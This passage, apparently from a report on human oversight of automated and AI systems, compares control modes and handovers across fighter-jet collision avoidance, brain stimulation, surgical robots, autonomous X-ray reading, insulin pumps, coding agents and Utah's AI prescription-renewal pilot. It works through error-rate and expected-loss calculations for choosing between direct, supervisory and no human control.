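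A fallback state therefore has its own available time for a human to intervene. If holding the rate is safe for 20 minutes, that is long enough on a ward where a nurse comes within five minutes, but not in the home of a patient whose nurse visits once a day.

### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) in American F-16 fighters has very little time to act. It protects against the pilot's errors, not an AI's, and uses fixed rules rather than machine learning.

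Most earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot. The computer calculates how much time remains before impact and triggers the manoeuvre, according to Space Daily's *NASA Pioneered Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Operational*. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a training flight in which a student blacked out under high acceleration. The student had less than four seconds to live and was unconscious, so a warning could not have helped. The system rolled the aircraft upright, pulled it into a climb at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and levelled it off.

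A simple calculation shows how late a guard can afford to be. The height that a recovery needs is roughly

h = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed of descent, t is the delay before the climb begins to take effect, and a is the upward acceleration. Suppose a jet is descending at 200 metres a second, four seconds from the ground, so that it has 800 metres left. Rolling upright takes one second and uses 200 metres. One of the five g only cancels gravity, which leaves about 39 metres per second squared to stop the descent, and that takes another 510 metres. The jet clears the ground by about 90 metres. If the guard had acted half a second later, the jet would have crashed. The calculation is optimistic for a steep dive, because the wings do not at first pull straight up.

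Acting earlier would give the system more margin but would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, reports that the flight path predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers were adjusted to protect pilots in more situations with fewer needless activations. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. A conscious pilot can therefore cancel an unwanted climb, which is a form of supervisory control if there is time to use it. The override does not help if the system fails to act, and an unconscious pilot has no control over the recovery.

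The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, counts 13 in *Auto GCAS*. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and their counts leave out needless activations. But an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without the system, so the saves are strong evidence that it can be right for a system to act without a human.

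### Brain stimulation that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Conventional stimulation is continuous and does not respond to changes in the patient's condition. An adaptive device measures brain activity and adjusts the strength of the pulses. One commercial version measures beta power, the strength of a particular brain rhythm, and compares it with two thresholds. It uses fixed rules that a clinician tunes for each patient, not machine learning.

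Nobody approves or watches the individual adjustments, so each one counts as no control. People can still correct the treatment as a whole, because patients can feel over hours or days that they are moving badly, and a clinician can then change the settings.

The device can also adapt to artefacts, which are electrical signals that do not reflect the brain activity of interest. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients with the commercial version and lists this maladaptation among the problems of programming it. A limit on the strength of the pulses would reduce the harm from such an error but wouldn't reveal it. Six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, and three had a significant improvement in both well-being and movement. The patients knew which kind of stimulation they were getting, which may have influenced how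 they felt.

The larger ADAPT-PD trial enrolled 68 people. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that the analysis excluded 23 of them (33.8%) because they could not tolerate the adaptive mode or their brain signal was too poor. Between about 45% and 65% of patients did better with adaptive than with continuous stimulation, depending on the control strategy. For longer follow-up, 43 people chose to stay on the adaptive mode. Those who went back to continuous stimulation left the study, so its later results describe people whom the adaptive mode suited. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the trial's comparisons were also unblinded.

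These numbers support limiting the adaptive mode to patients with a reliable signal. They also suggest that continuous stimulation, at a setting that has already worked, would be a suitable fallback. It needs no brain signal, so a faulty measurement can't disturb it, whereas switching the device off would bring back the symptoms it treats. In the trial, people decided when a patient should return to continuous stimulation. A device that can detect a bad signal could make the change itself.

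### COCIR's eye-surgery robot

When COCIR suggests taking the surgeon out of the loop, it cites the commentary *Artificial intelligence, robotics and eye surgery* (Urias, Patel and colleagues, 2019). The commentary gives good reasons for wanting a robot's help. A surgeon's hand trembles by about 100 micrometres from peak to peak, and accuracy in retinal surgery is at best 20 to 40 micrometres. The average person starts to feel a force at about 7.5 millinewtons, which is also enough to tear a rabbit's retina. A surgeon could therefore damage the retina, which does not regenerate, before feeling any resistance.

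These are physical limits of the surgeon's hand, whereas COCIR's argument is mainly about the surgeon's decisions and awareness. A robot can steady an instrument without deciding where it should go. Urias and colleagues expect people to keep a large and essential role, especially while the technology is young, and do not recommend removing the surgeon. They also list the loss of instrument awareness among the problems of current robots.

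Later trials have tested robots that surgeons steer. One is the Preceyes system, whose arm the surgeon moves with a joystick. *Advancements in robotic surgery for vitreoretinal diseases* reports that it is precise to 10 micrometres. In *Advantages of robotic assistance over a manual approach in simulated subretinal injections*, Ladha, Meenink and colleagues (2021) had nine surgeons inject an artificial retina with and without the robot. The robot reduced the instrument's median drift from 212 to 16 micrometres and its tremor from 18 to 1. The research team included people from the robot's manufacturer.

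The human trials have been small. *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* reports that surgeons used the robot to inject a drug under the retinas of three patients and succeeded in two. In the third, a cataract temporarily worsened and hid the tip of the instrument. A randomised trial with 12 patients followed, and again the surgeon guided the instrument.

Researchers have also tested other robots on animals. *Surgical Approaches to Retinal Gene Therapy* (2025) summarises a comparison on 72 pig eyes. Fluid leaked back in 14.3% of robotic injections and 66.7% of manual ones, but an investigator controlled the robot. *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Cell-Based Therapies in Retinal Disease* describes a system that combined a robot with computer vision. In an experiment with 48 rabbits, its first-attempt success rate was 91.7%, compared with 37.5% by hand. Nobody has independently repeated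 the experiment.

These studies are promising evidence for robotic assistance, but none shows that an operation is safer if the surgeon can't intervene. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a robot could cancel tremor or limit force too quickly for the surgeon to check each correction, while the surgeon steers and can stop the operation. Such a robot would be a hybrid device in Cobbaert's sense.

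Even that robot would need a fallback state. If it freezes with a needle in the eye, the patient is safe only while keeping still, and patients in the Preceyes trials could have moved because they had only a local anaesthetic. Pulling the needle out could also cause damage, so the right response may depend on the stage of the operation.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

There is much more evidence on chest X-rays. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, report a silent trial, in which software runs in the background without affecting patients' care. Over 12 months at five British hospital sites, the software analysed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 as normal. Experts judged that 31 of these were clinically significant misses, which Storey and colleagues report as 0.05% of all X-rays. But if the software had issued its own reports, only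 the X-rays it classified as normal would have gone without a radiologist's review, and the miss rate among those was 0.25%, or one in 400.

The choice of denominator makes an even greater difference between studies. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and gave the number of errors in each. Four of them show the range:

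| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal X-rays called normal | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of normal results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 749 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 1,011 | 33% | 0.10% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 299 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Several hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% |

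In the Indian study, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but just 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal, so only one in 1,000 of its normal results was wrong. The Danish software missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but 72% of the images in that study were abnormal, so about one in 13 of its normal results was wrong. Many of those abnormalities may have been minor. A hospital needs to know what percentage of abnormal X-rays the software misses and what percentage of its normal results are wrong, both measured on patients like its own. It also needs a count of the misses that mattered.

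Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. They estimate from pooled data that the software recognises 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. But they rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 were prospective. The larger of those two, with 575,549 X-rays, came from Vasilev's own group. The review lists no false alarms for that study. Yet the software held back about 45% of the images, which came from a general population, and the review elsewhere gives the usual prevalence of disease as 1% to 20%. The study's accuracy figures are therefore hard to accept.

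Even a correct result can mislead. In an example from Nash and colleagues, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even though the chest X-ray is normal. They also note that the profession has no agreed definition of "normal", and that British law still requires a human to sign the report.

Radiologists disagree about whether to remove that human. In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America, 68.4% sided with the radiologist Warren Gefter, who argued that AI was not ready to interpret chest X-rays entirely alone. Gefter accepts that AI does well at narrower tasks such as identifying normal images. But in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he says that autonomous reading would need reliable, continuous detection of drift (a change in performance over time), and that this does not yet exist.

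Vara claims to have built an automatic guard with a fallback state for its mammogram software. The guard tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the state of the software and daily performance signals at each site. If these go outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. The company's announcement gives no figures for how quickly the guard detects problems or how many it misses, so readers cannot yet judge from it whether the guard answers Gefter's objection. The fallback also requires radiologists with time to spare. If a clinic has cut its staff because the software reads half the images, returning to full human reading will create a backlog.

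### What review can find afterwards

The periodic review that COCIR proposes for its eye-surgery robot can reveal errors that no guard detected, but it can't restore a retina that the robot has already torn.

Review is also slow to find rare errors. If each case has a probability p of a serious error, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after n clean cases, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

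(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 operations without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 operations without a serious injury. The approximation is slightly too high for very small samples, but the exact upper bound is still 22% after 12 injury-free operations, the size of the randomised retinal trial.

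Autonomous reporting of X-rays also rules out the usual audits, which compare one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. Suppose a hospital issues 2,500 such reports a year and one in 400 contains a significant miss, roughly the volume per site and the miss rate in the trial by Storey and colleagues. By the same reasoning, radiologists would have to re-read about 1,200 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

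| Share of normal reports re-read | Time to a 95% chance of finding a miss | Expected misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 years | 60 |
| 20% | 2.4 years | 15 |
| 100% | 6 months | 3 |

The number of misses by then is about 3 divided by the share re-read, whatever the error rate. If five hospitals pool their audits and each re-reads 5%, they reach the same point in about two years instead of ten, but still after about 60 misses. The figures in the table also depend on the second reader finding every miss. Most misses in the trial by Storey and colleagues involved subtle or overlapping lesions, which a second reader could also miss, so a real audit would take longer.

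Detecting a change in the error rate is harder still. If the rate doubles, an audit of 1,200 images will find six misses on average instead of three. But even at the old rate, about 8% of such audits would find six or more by chance. Daily signals, such as the share of images the software labels normal, can reveal a sudden fault much sooner, but they are unlikely to reveal an error that has been there from the start.

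Finding errors through ordinary care is also slow. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes a British trial in which AI prioritised chest X-rays and radiologists also assessed them. When both the AI and the radiologist initially missed a lung cancer, the median wait for a diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 days when both judged the X-ray abnormal.

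A prompt audit can still help some of the patients whose X-rays it covers, though it could not help a patient with a torn retina. If radiologists re-read the selected images within a few days, a patient whose cancer they find may lose little time. But a hospital that re-reads 5% of its normal reports will leave out 95% of the patients with a missed cancer.

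## Moving control between human and AI

A function's control mode can change while the system is in use. An autopilot may hand an aircraft back to its pilots within a second, while a company may take months to stop checking each of an AI's decisions. In both cases, the human or the AI takes over work from the other, and people can get hurt if there is confusion about which of them is now responsible for it.

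### The steps of a transfer

Suppose a car that drives itself on motorways is approaching roadworks that its software can't handle. The software has to detect that the driver must take over, then alert the driver. The driver looks up and works out what is happening. Authority over the steering then passes to the driver, and the driver and the software both confirm that the driver has it.

The ISO/IEC specification TS 8200 defines terms for the later steps. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. Engagement of control is when a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement is when a controller releases them. A transfer of control requires both, but it doesn't require anyone to use the controls, so a driver who holds the wheel without knowing where the car is heading has still completed a transfer.

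The two basic faults come from mistimed engagement and disengagement. If a car releases the steering two seconds before the driver takes it, nobody steers for two seconds. If the driver takes it two seconds before the car releases it, both steer, possibly in different directions.

Designers can choose whether an overlap or a gap in control is more likely, and the better choice depends on the function. On a motorway, a short overlap is usually safer than a gap, as long as a rule determines whose input takes priority. When a drug is being given, an overlap can mean a double dose, while a short gap may only delay a dose. The confirmation step guards against both faults. TS 8200 notes that engagement can include a confirmation, but its definition does not require one.

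According to the specification's introduction, uncertainty can exist on both sides during a transfer, and designers should remove, minimise or mitigate it. A driver may not know whether the car is still braking, and the car may be unable to detect whether a driver with a hand on the wheel is ready. Uncertain states are unsafe under the specification's definitions, so a system that cannot determine who is in control is in an unsafe state even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

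Transfers also have a cost. ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources spent, including time and energy, and the side effects on the surroundings. According to the introduction, a transfer should take a reasonable time, stay within reasonable limits on space, energy and complexity, and interrupt either side as little as possible. An infusion pump that called a nurse every ten minutes might never leave a gap in control, but it would take the nurse away from other patients.

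### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, described in its July 2012 final report how an emergency transfer of control had gone wrong. The aircraft's autopilot used fixed rules, not machine learning.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit announced almost immediately that he had the controls, so the alert, the transfer of authority and the human's confirmation all worked.

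The crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and at one point a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

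The pilots had also taken over an aircraft that was easier to stall than usual, because the loss of reliable airspeed data had switched the flight computers to a mode without the normal stall protection. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

It then became unclear which of the two pilots had control. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the second co-pilot took priority over the controls, and the first took it back almost immediately. Neither announced it. Later, both moved their sidesticks at the same time. An A330's sidesticks aren't mechanically linked, so one pilot can't feel what the other is doing. Unless one pilot takes priority, the computer adds the two inputs together, so they can cancel out if one pilot pushes while the other pulls.

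The crew needed to know why the autopilot had disconnected, which readings they could still trust and what protection they had lost. A faster alert would have changed little. They had far more time than a driver gets on a motorway, although the chance of recovery must have ended well before the impact.

### A planned handover on the motorway

UN Regulation 157 sets out a transfer of control in much more detail. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without the driver having to watch the road. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and allowed automated lane changes.

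When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. The demand must escalate within four seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

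For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. The demand therefore has to start at least 524 metres before the event.

Ten seconds is enough for most awake drivers to take over. With the takeover times and spread used earlier, about 1% of drivers holding a device would need longer. The fallback manoeuvre covers those drivers and any who have fallen asleep. It prevents a gap in control, but it can leave a stationary car in the path of fast traffic.

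When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. This is better than accepting a hand on the wheel as proof of awareness, but the experiment by Endsley and Kiris suggests that a driver can watch the road and still understand the situation poorly.

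### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system divides control between the wearer and the device all day. Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used example, follows a set formula and uses no machine learning. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin. If it predicts a level above 180 milligrams per decilitre, it can also deliver a correction dose, at most once an hour and at 60% of the calculated amount. The wearer still has to enter each meal and confirm the dose for it.

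The wearer can suspend delivery, cancel the rest of a dose or switch the automation off. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and the only remedy is to eat or drink sugar.

The wearer and the device can both dose for the same meal. Suppose the wearer forgets to enter lunch and remembers an hour later. By then glucose has risen and the device has already given extra insulin, so the total may be too high if the wearer takes the full meal dose. A good dose calculator subtracts the insulin the device has given, but it can't subtract an injection the wearer took with a pen and never entered.

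A fully closed-loop system removes the meal announcement, so the wearer no longer approves any individual dose. The trials show a gain from both designs:

| Trial | People | Time in target range with the system | Time in range with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, six months (Brown and colleagues, 2019) | 168 | 71% | 59%, pump and sensor without automatic dosing |
| Fully closed loop, eight weeks (Boughton and colleagues, 2023) | 26 | 50% | 36%, pump and sensor |

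Both trials enrolled people with type 1 diabetes and used a glucose range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. The improvement over the comparison group was similar in both, at 11 percentage points for the hybrid system after statistical adjustment and 13 for the fully closed loop. The 21-point difference between the two systems' results does not measure the effect of dropping the meal announcement, because Boughton and colleagues chose adults whose glucose was poorly controlled, and their comparison group also did much worse than the other trial's.

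A 2023 trial by Petrovski and colleagues better shows how much the wearer's input helps. Among 34 adolescents using the same hybrid system, those who counted the carbohydrates in each meal spent 80.3% of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 73.5% for those who only chose a preset meal size. The difference is about an hour and a half a day. Less precise announcements made control worse because insulin delivered under the skin acts more slowly than most food, so a device that waits for glucose to rise starts late. But a person who often forgets meal doses may still do better with a device that doesn't require them.

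Both kinds of system depend on the glucose sensor. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about 3 million sensors in the United States were affected. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events that might be connected with the fault, and seven of deaths. These figures cover everyone who used the sensors, including people who dose by hand, so they don't show how many of the injuries involved an automated pump. Some automated pumps do use the Libre 3 Plus, and a false low would affect each function differently:

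| Function | Who acts | Effect of a falsely low reading | What the wearer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background flow | Device | It reduces or stops insulin that the body needs | Switch to a preset rate |
| Correction dose | Device | It withholds the dose | Take the dose by hand |
| Meal dose | Wearer | The calculator suggests too little, or the wearer skips the dose | Change the dose before confirming it |
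| Low-glucose alarm | Device alerts, wearer eats | The wearer eats sugar and raises glucose further | Check with a finger-prick test first |

The wearer offers no protection against a sensor error if they rely on the same sensor as the pump. When the sensor falsely shows low blood sugar, the pump stops the insulin and the wearer eats sugar. In a fully closed loop, the device also withholds the insulin for meals, and the wearer has no regular occasion to question the reading.

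Losing the signal altogether would be safer in one respect than receiving a wrong but plausible reading. If Control-IQ receives no readings for 20 minutes, it returns to the wearer's preset background rates. A wrong but plausible reading triggers no such change, because the device has not detected that it needs help, which is the first step in transferring control.

### How users hand over control to a coding agent

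Users of a coding agent hand over control by changing its settings as they get used to it, rather than on a schedule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this among users of Claude Code, whose default settings at the time required approval of each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

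Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. This fits a change from direct to supervisory control, since someone who has switched approval off has to stop the agent while it is working in order to intervene.

Sometimes the agent starts the transfer itself. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This helps when the agent can detect its own uncertainty. If it misunderstands the task but detects no uncertainty, a user still has to notice the mistake. The user may have a lot to check, because over three months the longest-running sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45.

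Anthropic could measure this because Claude Code is its own product, which let it link a user's requests and follow the work from start to finish. It also studied agents that other companies had built on its models, but acknowledges that it saw only individual actions there and couldn't reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences. So the evidence on how control moves comes from one product, used mainly for programming.

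The data don't show that users learn to supervise well. An interruption may stop a mistake or be a false intervention. Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt, which could account for some of the rise from 5% to 9%. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged nearly five a day or more, and these heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start.

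Anthropic interprets the change in settings as users steadily gaining trust, but adds that some may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Because it sells agents, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Since August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, new users no longer begin by approving every action, so the 20% figure no longer describes how new users start.

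### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried to plan a gradual transfer of control. Its pilot with Doctronic lets an AI renew a clinician's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

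A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back for review.

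The doctors' role shrinks in stages. Utah later approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
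| Doctor reviews a monthly sample | 5% to 10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Other accounts of the Doctronic terms differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put the first stage at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean far more review. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, which would mean far less. The signed agreement requires review of every case in that stage, though it allows the Office's director to approve changes to the plan in writing.

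In the first stage, the AI is under direct control, because nothing reaches the pharmacy until a doctor approves it. The later stages are harder to classify. A doctor who reviews a renewal the next day can still phone the patient, and one more day on an allergy tablet is unlikely to matter. But the permitted drugs also include apixaban, a blood thinner, which can do harm sooner if the patient has started bleeding. In the last stage, no doctor looks at 90% to 95% of renewals, and a monthly review may come after the patient has taken most of a 30-day supply. The pharmacist is then the only professional who sees every renewal in time to intervene.

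The patient numbers are small for judging safety. By the rule used earlier for error-free samples, if 250 patients were treated without a serious error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the bound is 3%, which is easier to accept for skin creams. The Doctronic agreement lists what to measure before each change of stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from April, says only that the system must first demonstrate "consistent safety".

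In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor.

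A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, a lenient standard because one approval was enough. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65, and about 22 would have neither doctor's approval. A renewal that a doctor wanted to delay for a blood test would not necessarily have hurt anyone. But if the system later issued 1,000 renewals a month and neither doctor would have approved 3% of them, a 10% sample would include about three of those 30.

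Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample of cases, and the Office has started an independent review. The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. They judged each case on information the AI had collected, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about something. In May, the Office took up part of this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

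An earlier status update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that after about three months neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its system and a doctor disagreed, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor had to approve every renewal, so these results can't show how well later checks would work.

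Critics object mainly to the pilot's second and third stages. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every case, which addresses the concern about current patients but not about the later stages. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

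Responsibility after the transfer is also disputed. Each renewal names a physician as the prescriber, and the agreement protects that physician from state licensing action for relying on the AI if they have no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic. But Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability, as TechTarget reports, and warned that a vendor could change a system after it was accepted without the same scrutiny. A patient's regular doctor might also assume that Doctronic is monitoring the drug while Doctronic relies on that doctor to order the blood tests, in which case no one orders them.

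Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but has since removed two drugs from its list, HealthDay reports, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. A second renewal pilot, with the company August AI, ranks drugs by risk and adds outside evaluators and better links to health records, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). August AI also needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human review, so reaching a certain number of patients will not be enough.

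The Doctronic agreement lets the state change or end the pilot at any time, but it sets no error rate at which doctors would go back to reviewing renewals before they are issued. If doctors in the second stage began to question 15% of renewals instead of 9%, the AI would keep issuing renewals without prior review until an official decided that the rate was too high.

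## Choosing a control mode for each function

The ICRC and COCIR give different but compatible advice about when to keep a human involved. A designer has to consider both whether people can predict what a system will do, which is the ICRC's main concern, and whether they have time to act, which is COCIR's. According to the ICRC, the more complex the task and its surroundings are, the more a system needs direct human control. COCIR argues that some actions demand such speed or accuracy that real-time human control would make them less safe.

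### Time and predictability

The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee its behaviour in a particular situation. An infusion pump that fails once in 10,000 doses is reliable, but it is unpredictable in situations where nobody knows how its software will respond, such as when a sensor comes loose. Complex surroundings make prediction harder because they produce more situations that nobody has tested. Machine learning makes it harder still, because users often can't tell how the software reaches its output.

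Combining predictability with the two time limits, for stopping a wrong action and for waiting for approval, gives a rough guide:

| Time available to a human | Predictable task and surroundings | Unpredictable task or surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The action can wait for approval | Any feasible mode, chosen by expected loss | Direct control |
| The action can't wait, but a person can stop a wrong one in time | Supervisory control, or no control with a guard | Supervisory control, with limits on use |
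| The action can't wait, and nobody can stop a wrong one in time | No control, with a guard | No mode is suitable, so restrict the use |

Similar functions can need different control modes. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares the warnings that pilots and drivers receive. An airliner's ground proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact and leaves the manoeuvre to the crew. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash, and the driver has had much less training than a pilot. It is therefore reasonable to let an airline crew respond to a warning, but a car may need to brake by itself.

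The bottom right cell is the hardest. Suppose a system adjusts a drug that changes blood pressure within seconds, and a hospital wants to use it on patients who arrive from road accidents with unknown injuries. A nurse has no time to approve each change or stop a wrong one. COCIR's argument would support taking the nurse out of the loop, but the patients would still be unpredictable. The hospital could instead use the system only on patients whose injuries doctors have already assessed, and only within a narrow range of doses.

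Armed forces already restrict autonomous weapons in this way. The ICRC reports that they use these weapons mostly to protect ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles. The weapons attack objects, not people, usually in places with few civilians, and crews mostly switch on the autonomous modes for limited periods. These limits keep the software out of many situations in which its behaviour would be hard to predict. A hospital that can't impose similar limits should not automate the function.

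*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) would choose a mode by risk alone. It would give AI full autonomy over low-risk tasks, require supervision for moderate risks, and let AI only support a human decision where the risk is high, as with surgical robots and autonomous weapons. This rule is simple and works where high-risk actions can wait, but it would require someone to approve a shock from an implanted defibrillator when the patient may be unconscious and alone. High risk is a good reason to demand stronger evidence and tighter limits, but human approval is only practical when there is time for it.

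The choice also depends on how finely a designer divides the work. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A US National Research Council committee used this division for air traffic control. It recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making most decisions.

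A small supporting action may need a different control mode from the main one. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground warning by applying full thrust and climbing. But they had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have avoided the crash if it had retracted the brakes automatically. The pilots could still decide whether to climb, while the aircraft retracted the brakes without asking them, because extended brakes obviously conflict with full thrust.

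### Comparing expected losses

When more than one mode is feasible, a designer can compare their average harm per action. Suppose a device makes an error in 1% of its actions, and each unstopped error causes 100 units of harm. In every mode, an automatic guard stops 30% of the errors.

Under no control, the remaining errors cost 0.01 × 0.70 × 100 = 0.70 units per action. Under supervisory control, suppose the supervisor notices half of the remaining errors and stops 40% of those in time. The supervisor then prevents 20% of the remaining errors, which reduces the loss to 0.56, plus the cost of false interventions. Under direct control, a reviewer who catches 70% of the remaining errors reduces the loss to 0.21, plus the cost of waiting and of refusing correct actions. In general,

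expected loss per action = p·L·(1 − g)·(1 − r) + k

where p is the share of actions that are wrong, L is the harm from an error and g is the share of errors that the guard stops. The share of the remaining errors that a human stops is r, and k is the extra cost per action of involving that human. For no control, r and k are both zero. Involving a human therefore reduces the expected loss if

k < p·L·(1 − g)·r

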